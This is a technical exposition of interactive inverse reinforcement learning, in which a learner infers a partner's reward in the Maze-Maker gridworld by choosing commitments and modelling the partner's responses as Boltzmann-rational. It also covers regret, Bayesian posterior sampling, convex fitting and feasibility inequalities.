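# Learning a human partner's reward function by choosing what to show them, with Boltzmann-rational models of their responses

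## The repeated interaction between a learner and a partner who knows the goal

Interactive inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants while sharing a task with them. The partner, typically a person, knows what counts as success. The learner, a machine, has to infer it from the partner's behaviour. The learner's own actions change what the partner can do, and therefore what the learner can infer from the partner's behaviour.

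*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) illustrates the problem with a maze in which locked doors block the partner's way to a target. Only the learner can unlock the doors, but it doesn't know where the target is. The simulations use a version called Maze-Maker, in which the two agents steer a cart around a seven-by-seven grid containing three prizes, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The partner knows where the prizes are. At every step the learner unlocks exactly two of the four doors around the cart, and the partner pushes the cart in one of four directions. A push against a locked door leaves the cart where it was. An attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the cart ends up in a random neighbouring cell.

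### The vocabulary of decision processes

The standard model for tasks of this kind is the Markov decision process, which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out in full for a single agent. With two agents it has these parts:

- A state $s$, from a finite set $\mathcal{S}$, is everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next. In Maze-Maker that means the cart's cell and which prizes remain, so there are 49 × 8 = 392 states.
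- An action is what an agent does in one step: $a$ for the learner (which doors to unlock) and $b$ for the partner (which way to push).
- The transition function $\mathcal{P}(s' \mid s, a, b)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agents take actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$.
- The reward function $r(s)$ assigns each state a number, and both agents want as much reward as possible over time.
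- The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the figure in Maze-Maker, a prize ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value.
- A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state: $\pi^1(a \mid s)$ for the learner and $\pi^2(b \mid s)$ for the partner. The superscripts are labels, not powers.
- The value of a state is the discounted reward the two agents can expect to collect from there on if they follow their policies:

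$$V_{\pi^1,\pi^2}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

- The Q-value $Q_{\pi^1,\pi^2}(s,a,b)$ is the same expectation when the agents first take actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$ and only then follow their policies.

Since there are finitely many states, their values form a vector, and the definition above reduces to $V = (I - \gamma \mathcal{P}_{\pi^1,\pi^2})^{-1} r$, where $\mathcal{P}_{\pi^1,\pi^2}$ is the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the two policies. Value is therefore linear in the reward. Much of the theory of reward inference depends on this linearity, because it means that the rewards that would explain a given behaviour are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities.

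### Why one fixed task is not enough

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for a policy that maximises them. Chi and colleagues note that in a single-agent process, at least one deterministic policy is best from every state. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour, assumes it is optimal or nearly so, and looks for the reward function that explains it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that this assumption fails for people who are still learning how to act well in the environment.

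Even when the demonstrator acts perfectly, a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The extreme case is a constant reward. If every state gives a reward of $c$, then every policy has value $c/(1-\gamma)$ from every state, so every policy is optimal. A constant reward is therefore consistent with any demonstration, even though it expresses no preference.

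Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to every state, changes no decision, so a learner loses nothing by being unable to tell these versions apart. Other ambiguity is harmful. In a maze whose open doors form a single corridor from the start to the north-east corner, the partner might walk to the corner and stay there. That walk is equally consistent with a reward at the corner and with a larger reward in a closed-off cell that the partner could not reach. A learner deciding which doors to open needs to know which is true, and it cannot find out by watching more walks down the same corridor.

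More data of the same kind does not in general help either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) state that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function, an observation they credit to Stuart Russell in 1998. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit the observed policy, taking the one that most sharply separates that policy from the alternatives. This gives a definite answer, but the choice comes from the heuristic rather than the demonstrator's behaviour. The learner in the maze can instead change the doors and watch again.

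### The protocol

Kleine Büning and colleagues organise the interaction as a sequence of episodes. In episode $t$:

1. The learner commits to a policy $\pi^1_t$, which it will follow until the episode ends.
2. The partner sees this commitment and responds with a policy $\pi^2_t$ of their own.
3. The two agents carry out their policies, and the learner observes either the partner's whole policy $\pi^2_t$ (full observation) or only one trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that actually occurred (partial observation).

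In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. After step 3, the learner updates its estimate of the reward and uses everything observed so far to choose its next commitment.

Full observation gives the learner much more information than partial observation. The learner sees the partner's policy, which specifies what the partner would do in all 392 states of Maze-Maker, including those the cart never entered, whereas a trajectory covers only the states along one route. If the partner sometimes errs, a single odd move in that trajectory may mean nothing. In the 2022 simulations of partial observation, each episode ended with probability 0.1 at every step, so the learner typically had around ten moves to learn from. Full observation is mostly used to prove theorems, but it approximates what the learner would see in a very long episode, or by repeating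 the same commitment many times until the partner's habits are clear.

Both agents know the transition function, so the learner understands how doors and carts work. It does not know the reward function, and it never observes any reward, not even the points the pair have just earned. It therefore cannot learn by ordinary trial and error, and the partner's choices are its only evidence about the goal.

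The second step is demanding because the partner must understand the learner's policy in advance. In the maze, a deterministic commitment is like a floor plan showing which doors will open in which cell (strictly, one plan for each combination of remaining prizes), which a person can read. A complete policy for a household robot would be much harder to understand. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave for future work the case in which the partner sees the learner's actions but doesn't know its policy in advance.

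They also assume that both agents want the same thing. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, use the same door-opening example but drop this assumption and allow any relation between the two reward functions. In their example of a mixed case, a vehicle at an intersection has to infer where a pedestrian is going and give way, but it also has its own destination. A shared reward is the natural case for a helper whose only purpose is to serve the partner's goal.

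### A commitment is a choice of environment

Once the learner has fixed its policy, the partner no longer faces another decision-maker, only a world with certain odds. Averaging over the learner's actions gives those odds:

$$\mathcal{P}_{\pi^1}(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_{a} \pi^1(a \mid s)\, \mathcal{P}(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

Suppose, ignoring the cart's random slips, that in some cell the learner's policy unlocks the north and east doors with probability 0.7 and the south and west doors with probability 0.3. A push to the east then moves the cart east with probability 0.7 and leaves it in place with probability 0.3, so to the partner the east door is one that sticks three times in ten.

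The partner now faces a one-person decision problem, called the induced environment, with states $\mathcal{S}$, the partner's own actions, transitions $\mathcal{P}_{\pi^1}$, the true reward function $r^*$ and discount factor $\gamma$. Only the transitions depend on the learner's commitment, and the reward function stays the same across episodes. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to designing an environment for the partner, and the learner can treat each response as a demonstration in that environment. Existing inverse reinforcement learning methods then apply to each episode.

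The quantity that links the reward to the partner's behaviour is the best value the partner can still obtain after taking action $b$ in state $s$, given the commitment:

$$Q^*_{\pi^1}(s,b) = \max_{\pi^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^1}\left[Q_{\pi^1,\pi^2}(s,a,b)\right].$$

A perfect partner always takes an action with the highest $Q^*_{\pi^1}$. A fallible partner is usually modeled as Boltzmann-rational, which means it takes better actions more often than worse ones. In both models, depending on the commitment, the same push to the east may show that something valuable lies to the east or only that the way north was blocked.

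In a small demonstration, Kleine Büning and colleagues placed a reward in the top right corner of three different mazes, simulated a slightly erratic partner in each, and ran a standard inference method on the partner's complete policy. The three estimates differed even though the reward was the same, and each reflected the layout of its maze. This dependence on the maze is a source of error when the learner is limited to one, and it gives a learner that can choose the maze reason to ask which layouts would be most informative.

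The task itself limits the choice. The learner in Maze-Maker must open exactly two doors at each step, so it can neither seal the cart in nor throw the whole grid open, and no policy will carry the cart across the maze in one move. One measure of this power, which Kleine Büning and colleagues borrow from earlier work on cooperation, is the learner's influence: the largest change in the next-state probabilities that the learner can cause by switching actions while the partner's action stays the same,

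$$\max_{s,\,a,\,a',\,b}\; \lVert \mathcal{P}(\cdot \mid s,a,b) - \mathcal{P}(\cdot \mid s,a',b) \rVert_1.$$

It runs from 0 to 2. A door that decides whether the cart moves gives the maximum of 2 if there are no slips. At 0, the learner's actions make no difference, so every commitment induces the same environment and the problem reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with all its ambiguity. The partner's actions must also affect what happens. Otherwise, the partner would have no reason to prefer one action to another, and the learner could learn nothing about the goal by watching.

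### Regret

A learner could spend every episode on revealing but useless mazes and end up with an excellent estimate of the reward and an exasperated partner. To score cooperation as well as knowledge, researchers use regret, the value lost by comparison with the best the learner could have done had it known the reward. Write $\pi^2(\pi^1)$ for the partner's response to commitment $\pi^1$, and let $D$ be the distribution of starting states. The benchmark is the value of the best commitment,

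$$V^* = \max_{\pi^1} \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim D}\left[V_{\pi^1,\pi^2(\pi^1)}(s_0)\right],$$

and the per-episode regret of a commitment $\pi^1$ is its shortfall from that benchmark,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi^1) = V^* - \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim D}\left[V_{\pi^1,\pi^2(\pi^1)}(s_0)\right].$$

Cumulative regret, which Kleine Büning and colleagues call online regret, is the sum of the per-episode regrets over $T$ episodes, $\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}(\pi^1_t)$. If the best commitment is worth 4 and the learner's first three commitments are worth 1, 3 and 4, the per-episode regrets are 3, 1 and 0, and the cumulative regret is 4. A learner is called no-regret when its average regret per episode tends to zero as the number of episodes grows.

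The learner's regret is the reward lost by failing to choose the commitment that best suits this particular partner, given the mistakes the partner makes. Such a partner will usually earn less than two flawless agents could, but regret does not include that loss. Regret can fall to zero while the learner is still unsure which of two reward functions is true, if both call for the same commitment. Researchers can compute regret in simulations, where they know the true reward, but the learner cannot because it never observes rewards.

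### A partner who teaches

An older formulation, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), gives the partner a more active part. It defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, only the human knows the reward's parameters $\theta$, and each observes the other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies that together maximize the shared reward. The human's policy can take the robot's current belief into account, so the human may do better overall by giving up some reward now to correct that belief.

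In their example, the human makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot starts out regarding every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A human with $\theta = 0.49$ slightly prefers staples and, ignoring the robot, would make two of them, worth 1.02. The robot would then conclude that $\theta$ is below one half, with a mean of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas a human who maximised immediate reward would do so only at exactly 0.5.

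Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later found the same behaviour in larger problems. In the solutions they computed in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the human teaches and the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching.

In the commitment protocol, the partner does none of this. They respond to the floor plan in front of them, and the learner has to make that response informative. This assumption is reasonable within a single episode, because the learner has already fixed its policy and no signal from the partner can change it before the episode ends. It is harder to defend across episodes. A partner who expects to meet the learner again has the same motive as the human with the paperclips, and may take a detour now to show the learner what they want. However, the cooperative solution assumes that both sides have settled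 on matching policies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves describe as infeasible in reality, since nobody can program the human.

Recent work in the cooperative tradition has also simplified the human. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) use the newer name, assistance games, and train an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft without being told the design. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible designs, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. With the assistant's help, a simulated builder needed 158 actions instead of 200 and finished about 80% of the house instead of 71%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions. The simulated builder chooses actions based on the current state and the design, not on what the assistant believes, so it does not tailor them to teach the assistant. Unlike the learner in the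 maze, which must keep its commitment until the episode ends, the assistant revises its guess about the design after every block the builder places or breaks.

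## The Boltzmann model of a response and how it is inverted

Before the learner can conclude anything from a push to the east, it needs to know how likely that push would be under each reward function it is considering. If it assumes a perfect partner, one slip of attention can rule out the true reward for good. The Boltzmann model avoids this by giving every action some probability and better actions more. For a partner facing the commitment $\pi^1$, Kleine Büning and colleagues use

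$$\pi^2(b \mid s, \pi^1) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*_{\pi^1}(s,b)\right)}{\sum_{b'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*_{\pi^1}(s,b')\right)}.$$

The parameter $\beta$, called the inverse temperature, measures how closely the partner's choices follow value. At $\beta = 0$ the partner chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows the probability that they choose a highest-value option approaches 1. Game theorists call the same formula quantal response or logit choice and usually write $\lambda$ for the parameter.

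If the partner has two actions whose values differ by 0.5, they take the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5\beta})$, which is 0.62 at $\beta = 1$, 0.88 at $\beta = 4$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 10$. With one good action and three that are each worse by 0.5, the probabilities fall to 0.35, 0.71 and 0.98. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments on people that put $\lambda$, its equivalent of $\beta$, at 7.6 and others that put it between 4 and 16, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1.

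Discounting makes the same partner look more careless when a prize is far away. Suppose only the 3-point prize is left in Maze-Maker, and ignore the cart's slips. With the prize $k$ steps away, a useful push is worth $3 \times 0.9^k$, and a push against a locked door, which wastes a step, is worth a tenth less. At $\beta = 10$ and five steps away, the gap in value is 0.18, and the partner is about six times as likely to make a given useful push as a given wasted one. At twelve steps, the gap is 0.08 and the ratio is only 2.3. Wasted pushes at that distance are therefore weak evidence that the partner doesn't want the prize.

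### Where the formula comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the ratio between the probabilities of two options should not depend on which other options are available. Each option then has a positive weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options. The weights are exponential in value if the ratio is also a function $g(d)$ of only the difference $d$ between the two options' values. The ratio for A over C is the ratio for A over B times the ratio for B over C, so $g(d_1 + d_2) = g(d_1)\,g(d_2)$, where $d_1$ is the difference in value between A and B and $d_2$ is the difference between B and C. The only increasing functions with this property are $g(d) = e^{\beta d}$ with $\beta > 0$.

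Under Luce's condition, counting the same option twice raises the total predicted probability of choosing it. In Maze-Maker, pushing against either of the two locked doors has the same effect, but the formula treats the two pushes as separate actions. It therefore predicts more wasted steps than it would if the partner had a single "wait" button.

Another derivation puts the randomness in the partner's perception. As Wu and colleagues note, a quantal response is the same as a perfect response to payoffs disturbed by noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values. Let $v_b = \beta Q^*_{\pi^1}(s,b)$, and suppose the partner perceives $v_b + \varepsilon_b$ and picks the action with the largest total. The errors are independent, with $P(\varepsilon_b \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. Writing $W = \sum_{b'} e^{v_{b'}}$, the probability of choosing $b$ is

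$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{v_b - u} \exp\left(-W e^{-u}\right) du = \frac{e^{v_b}}{W}.$$

The integrand is the probability density for perceiving the value of action $b$ as $u$ and the value of every other action as less than $u$. The errors have a standard deviation of about $1.28/\beta$ in units of reward, or 0.32 at $\beta = 4$.

A third argument describes what an observer can justifiably assume. The economist Herbert Simon suggested that people satisfice, settling for an option that is good enough. Suppose the learner knows only that the partner's expected value falls short of the best available by some amount $\varepsilon$. Many distributions over actions fit that description, and the one with the greatest entropy, $-\sum_b p(b) \log p(b)$, adds the least to what the learner knows. Maximising entropy with a multiplier $\beta$ on expected value and another, $\mu$, to make the probabilities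 sum to one gives

$$-\log p(b) - 1 + \beta Q(b) + \mu = 0,$$

so $p(b)$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(b)}$. The smaller the shortfall, the larger $\beta$ must be. For two actions 0.5 apart, $\beta = 1$, 4 and 10 correspond to average shortfalls of 0.19, 0.06 and 0.003.

All three arguments lead to the same formula for one choice, but they have different implications for whether $\beta$ stays constant across choices. If $\beta$ describes perceptual noise, it may well be a stable trait of the partner. If it comes from a fixed tolerance for loss, it changes with the stakes. For example, a partner who accepts an average loss of 0.06 has $\beta = 4$ when the gap is 0.5 but only about 2.8 when the gap is 1. A learner that uses a single $\beta$ for responses from many mazes assumes that $\beta$ is stable, as in the perceptual-noise interpretation.

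### Two models with the same name

In a one-off choice, the Boltzmann formula also describes a partner who maximises expected value plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy of their choice. When the task has many steps, this entropy bonus can be added in two ways, which give different models.

The first is the model above, a softmax (the exponential formula) over optimal Q-values, which satisfy

$$Q^*(s,b) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{P}_{\pi^1}(s' \mid s,b)\, \max_{b'} Q^*(s',b').$$

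The maximum means that the partner judges each action as if they would behave perfectly from the next step on, even though they won't. The other model is the optimal policy of an entropy-regularised problem, in which the partner maximises total reward plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy of their choices at every step. The policy is again proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, but in the equation for $Q$ a "soft" maximum replaces the ordinary one:

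$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{b'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q(s',b')\right).$$

With $n$ equally good actions, the soft maximum exceeds the ordinary maximum by $(\log n)/\beta$, so this partner favors states with many good actions.

For example, a partner might face a fork where the left path leads to a prize worth 1 and the right path leads to a junction with four corridors, each ending in a prize worth 0.9. With no discounting and $\beta = 4$, the left path is worth 0.1 more under the first model, and the partner takes it with probability 0.60. Under the second model, the junction is worth $0.9 + (\log 4)/4 \approx 1.25$, so the partner goes left with probability 0.27. A learner that assumed the first model but watched a partner who followed the second would conclude that the right path was worth about 0.25 more than the left, when it is actually worth 0.1 less.

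Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. They ask when a learner with unlimited data would still rank all policies correctly despite having the wrong model of the partner. A learner that assumes a softmax over optimal Q-values is guaranteed to do so if its only error is in $\beta$, but not if it makes any other error. The same holds for the entropy-regularised model. Neither model can therefore replace the other, and a guarantee proved for one does not automatically hold for the other.

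The two are easy to confuse because papers apply the label "Boltzmann-rational" to both. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reserves it for the softmax over optimal Q-values. Kleine Büning and colleagues use that model, as do *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026). However, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) applies the label to an expert whose Q-values come from the soft equation.

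Recent statistical theory mostly concerns the entropy-regularised model. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use it with a known inverse temperature $\eta$ in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) use it with a known temperature $\beta$ in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, so a larger $\beta$ means a noisier partner. Both papers' error bounds do not directly cover the simulated partner in Maze-Maker, who follows the other model. The two models coincide when the partner makes only one choice per round, as in the games used by Wu and colleagues and in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025).

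### Reading values from choices

To invert the model, divide the probability of one action by that of another. The denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\log \frac{\pi^2(b \mid s,\pi^1)}{\pi^2(b' \mid s,\pi^1)} = \beta\left(Q^*_{\pi^1}(s,b) - Q^*_{\pi^1}(s,b')\right).$$

The log-odds of two actions are $\beta$ times the gap in their values. Under full observation, a learner that knows $\beta$ can compute every gap exactly. A partner who goes east with probability 0.88 and north with probability 0.12 has log-odds of 2, so at $\beta = 4$ going east is worth 0.5 more than going north.

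With a limited number of observations, the learner has to estimate the odds. If the partner goes east in 22 of 25 independent visits to the same cell, the estimated gap at $\beta = 4$ is again 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.15. If they go east all 25 times, the estimated log-odds are infinite, so the learner needs a prior on how large rewards can be.

The identity gives only the differences between action values in a state. As Bajgar and colleagues note, adding 10 to the value of every action in a state leaves the partner's behaviour there unchanged. But recovering the reward also requires the values themselves, because the learner would have to subtract the discounted value of the next state from the value of the current one. This is one source of the ambiguity that more data from the same environment cannot remove.

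Scale is a separate problem, and changing the environment doesn't solve it. If every reward doubles, every optimal Q-value doubles too. Halving $\beta$ at the same time gives

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot 2Q^*_{\pi^1}(s,b) = \beta\, Q^*_{\pi^1}(s,b),$$

and the partner's behaviour stays exactly the same. This is true for every commitment, so no choice of maze can distinguish a partner who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from one who cares half as much and chooses twice as carefully. The same is true of the entropy-regularised model, where doubling both the rewards and the weight on entropy merely doubles the whole objective.

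Researchers deal with this by fixing either the inverse temperature or the scale of the reward. Villin and colleagues assume that the inverse temperature is known, and Wu and colleagues take theirs, $\lambda$, from earlier experiments. Kleine Büning and colleagues instead fix the scale of the reward and estimate $\beta$ along with the reward. They consider only reward functions on the simplex, where no state's reward is negative and the rewards sum to 1. This excludes no preferences, because any non-constant reward function can be shifted and rescaled to lie on the simplex.

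An estimate of $\beta$ therefore means little without the unit of reward. In Maze-Maker the partner can collect each prize in four states, one for each combination of the other two prizes, so the points over all 392 states add up to $4 \times (1+2+3) = 24$. A partner with $\beta = 10$ when rewards are measured in points has $\beta = 240$ when they are rescaled to add up to 1.

The learner usually doesn't need the reward's true scale. The best commitment depends on how the partner will respond and how the possible outcomes compare, and the product of $\beta$ and the reward determines both. The scale would matter if the learner had to weigh the partner's goal against something measured separately, such as the cost of electricity.

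### Updating on responses

Suppose the learner has narrowed the possibilities to two. Either the prize is to the east, and an eastward push is worth 0.5 more than a northward one, or it is to the north, and the reverse is true. The learner considers these equally likely, knows that $\beta = 4$, and has opened only those two doors. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the partner never pushes against a locked door. The partner goes east. That response had probability 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the prize is to the east becomes

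$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88.$$

If the learner repeats the situation and the partner goes east again, the probability rises to $0.88^2/(0.88^2 + 0.12^2) = 0.98$. Each eastward push adds $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ to the log-odds, and a northward push would subtract 2.

The assumed $\beta$ determines how fast the learner becomes confident. At $\beta = 1$, two eastward pushes would bring the probability only to 0.73, while at $\beta = 10$ a single push would bring it to 0.99. A learner that overestimates $\beta$ will be overconfident.

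The learner can also infer $\beta$ from how consistent the responses are. Suppose it initially considers $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 10$ equally likely, wherever the prize is. After two eastward pushes, the probability that the prize is to the east is 0.91, and the probability that $\beta = 10$ is 0.65. If the partner instead pushes east once and north once, the learner returns to even odds about the prize but gives $\beta = 1$ a probability of 0.97. This works only because the gap is fixed at 0.5 under both hypotheses. If the gap could vary, a small gap would explain the inconsistency just as well as a small $\beta$.

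The general calculation has the same form. After $t$ episodes with commitments $\pi^1_1, \ldots, \pi^1_t$ and trajectories $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_t$, the posterior (the learner's updated belief) is

$$P(r, \beta \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(r)\, P(\beta) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \prod_{h} \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*_{\pi^1_i}(s_{i,h}, b_{i,h}; r)\right)}{\sum_{b'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*_{\pi^1_i}(s_{i,h}, b'; r)\right)},$$

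where $s_{i,h}$ and $b_{i,h}$ are the state and the partner's action at step $h$ of episode $i$. Each episode has its own Q-values because it has its own induced environment. The probabilities of the cart's slips do not appear, since they are the same whatever the reward and so cancel. The denominators have to stay, because they change with both $r$ and $\beta$.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the partner's errors are independent once $r$ and $\beta$ are given. If the partner has misread the floor plan and makes the same mistake ten times, the formula counts the repeated mistake as ten separate pieces of evidence.

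### Sampling from the posterior

With 392 states, the learner cannot list every possible reward function. Kleine Büning and colleagues draw samples from the posterior with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk that spends more time where the posterior is higher. They start with a uniform prior over the simplex and an exponential prior for $\beta$. The walk moves over a grid of points on the simplex, and each step goes as follows:

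1. Propose a neighbouring reward function, for example by moving a small amount of reward from one state to another.
2. Propose a new $\beta$ from a Gamma distribution that depends on the current one.
3. Work out the partner's optimal Q-values under the proposed reward for every commitment so far, and use them to calculate the right-hand side of the formula above.
4. Move to the proposal if it scores higher than the current pair. If it scores lower, move with probability equal to the ratio of the two scores, and otherwise stay put. (The scores include a correction for proposals that are likelier in one direction than the other.)

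After a set number of steps, the learner averages the sampled rewards and $\beta$ values, then computes its next commitment from those averages. The next episode's walk starts from the last sample. Kleine Büning and colleagues found these small moves more efficient and more robust than other proposals, such as drawing rewards from a Dirichlet distribution.

Step 3 takes the most computation. After 20 episodes with 20 different commitments, a walk of 1,000 steps requires solving 20,000 planning problems. Bajgar and colleagues describe this repeated planning as a notorious obstacle, and it has affected Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning since Ramachandran and Amir introduced the method in 2007. One remedy is to sample Q-values instead of rewards. The reward can then be computed from the Q-values with one application of the equation that links them, which avoids the planning needed to compute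 optimal Q-values from a reward.

The ValueWalk algorithm (2024) works this way. The experiments in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used ValueWalk where every state had its own random reward, and used PolicyWalk, an older reward-based sampler, in a more structured environment. The experiments ran the sampler from scratch after each new round of demonstrations, with 100 warm-up steps followed by 200 to 1,000 more, depending on the environment.

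Variational inference avoids the random walk by fitting a simpler distribution to the posterior. In the 2025 experiments, the uncertainty estimates from an early version, from 2021, were too unreliable for choosing queries. That version kept only a single best estimate of the Q-values, which made its posterior much too narrow, according to Bajgar and colleagues. Their method fits a joint Gaussian distribution over the Q-values, including their correlations. It is the first Bayesian method to learn rewards from raw pixels, which it did in two Atari games.

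These shortcuts help less in the interactive setting. Q-values for one maze immediately give a reward function, but the learner must still plan in every other maze to find out what that reward predicts there.

### Fitting the reward by convex optimisation

The alternative to a full posterior is to find the single reward function that fits best. This becomes much easier if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r_\theta(s,b) = \langle \theta, \phi(s,b) \rangle$. In a maze there could be one feature per cell, with the weights in $\theta$ saying how much each cell is worth. For the entropy-regularised model, Villin and colleagues minimise a loss which, apart from one refinement, is

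$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i} \left[ V_i^*(\theta) - \langle \theta, \hat{\phi}_i \rangle \right].$$

Here $V_i^*(\theta)$ is the best entropy-regularised value the partner could achieve in environment $i$ if $\theta$ were the true parameter, and $\hat{\phi}_i$ is the total of each feature along a trajectory, averaged over the trajectories the learner saw there. The refinement ignores, in each environment, any component of $\theta$ that the environment cannot reveal, so sampling noise does not push the estimate in those directions.

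This loss is convex, so any minimum the learner finds is global. For a fixed policy, value is a linear function of $\theta$ plus a constant for entropy. $V_i^*$ is the maximum of these functions, so it is convex. The gradient of the loss is the difference between the predicted and observed feature totals. If the partner spends more time in the north-east corner than the model predicts, the learner raises the weight on that corner. Fitting stops when the predicted and observed totals match.

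Maximum likelihood chooses the $\theta$ that makes the observed actions most probable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that minimizing the loss above gives the same result when transitions are deterministic, and also in the limit of unlimited data. With random transitions and limited data the two differ, because the feature totals depend partly on luck. If the cart slips into a valuable cell, the loss counts the visit as some evidence that the partner wanted to go there. The likelihood depends only on which actions the partner chose in the states they reached, so such accidents don't affect it, but it is no longer convex in general. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm for random transitions can both make the best use of the data and run efficiently.

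Local optima are not a problem in one-step games, where Wu and colleagues fit the follower's payoffs by minimising a convex function that amounts to the negative log-likelihood. But for a softmax over optimal Q-values in a multi-step task, the negative log-likelihood is the difference of two convex functions, and that difference need not be convex even when transitions are deterministic. A learner using this model must either risk finding only a local optimum or spend computation on sampling.

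Larger problems call for neural networks, which make the optimization non-convex. Kleine Buening and colleagues extended an adversarial maximum-likelihood method to several environments by training one shared reward network and a separate correction term for each environment. They found the inference unstable, though collecting several demonstrations in each environment helped.

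## What can be guaranteed when the partner responds perfectly

As $\beta$ grows without limit, the Boltzmann partner becomes one who never errs. This partner's choices reveal only which action is better, whereas the choice probabilities of a partner with finite $\beta$ also reveal how much better it is. But the learner can trust every choice a perfect partner makes, so a single response that is suboptimal under a reward function rules that function out.

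### Inequalities from a response

Kleine Büning and colleagues call a reward function feasible if it makes the partner's observed policy optimal in the induced environment. They adapt a test from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The reward $r$ is feasible if and only if, for every action $b$ open to the partner,

$$\left(\mathcal{P}_{\pi^1,\pi^2} - \mathcal{P}_{\pi^1,b}\right)\left(I - \gamma \mathcal{P}_{\pi^1,\pi^2}\right)^{-1} r \succeq 0.$$

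Here $\mathcal{P}_{\pi^1,b}$ holds the transition probabilities when the partner always takes $b$, and $\succeq 0$ means that no entry is negative. The product of the last two factors is the vector of state values. Each row therefore requires that, from one state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under the partner's actual choice as under $b$. The reward in the current state drops out because the partner collects it either way.

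In Maze-Maker, the partner passes over three actions in each of 392 states, so one fully observed response yields 1,176 inequalities. Each is linear in $r$ and restricts it to one side of a hyperplane through the origin. The response to a new commitment adds another 1,176 inequalities. The set of feasible rewards can shrink but never grow, and it always contains the true reward. Repeating an old commitment adds nothing unless the partner was indifferent between actions in some state and chooses differently the second time.

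Each inequality gives only an order, but a series of them can measure how much the partner values something. Suppose there are three rooms that the partner cannot leave after entering, worth 0, $x$ and 1 per step, and the learner knows only that $x$ is between 0 and 1. The learner can arrange the doors so that one push leads to the middle room, and another leads to the best room with probability $p$ and otherwise to the worst. The partner takes the gamble if $p > x$ and the middle room if $p < x$, so the learner can determine $x$ as precisely as it likes by varying $p$ between episodes.

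### What one ideal commitment could reveal

No commitment can reveal the scale of the reward or a constant added to every state. Multiplying a reward $r$ by $\lambda_1 > 0$ and adding $\lambda_2$ to every state turns each value $v$ into $\lambda_1 v + \lambda_2/(1-\gamma)$, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Kleine Büning and colleagues call the resulting rewards the positive affine transformations of $r$, written $\mathrm{Aff}(r)$. Their definition allows $\lambda_1 = 0$, so the set also contains the constant rewards, which are always feasible. The non-constant members all have the same optimal joint policies, so a learner that finds any one of them knows enough to cooperate perfectly.

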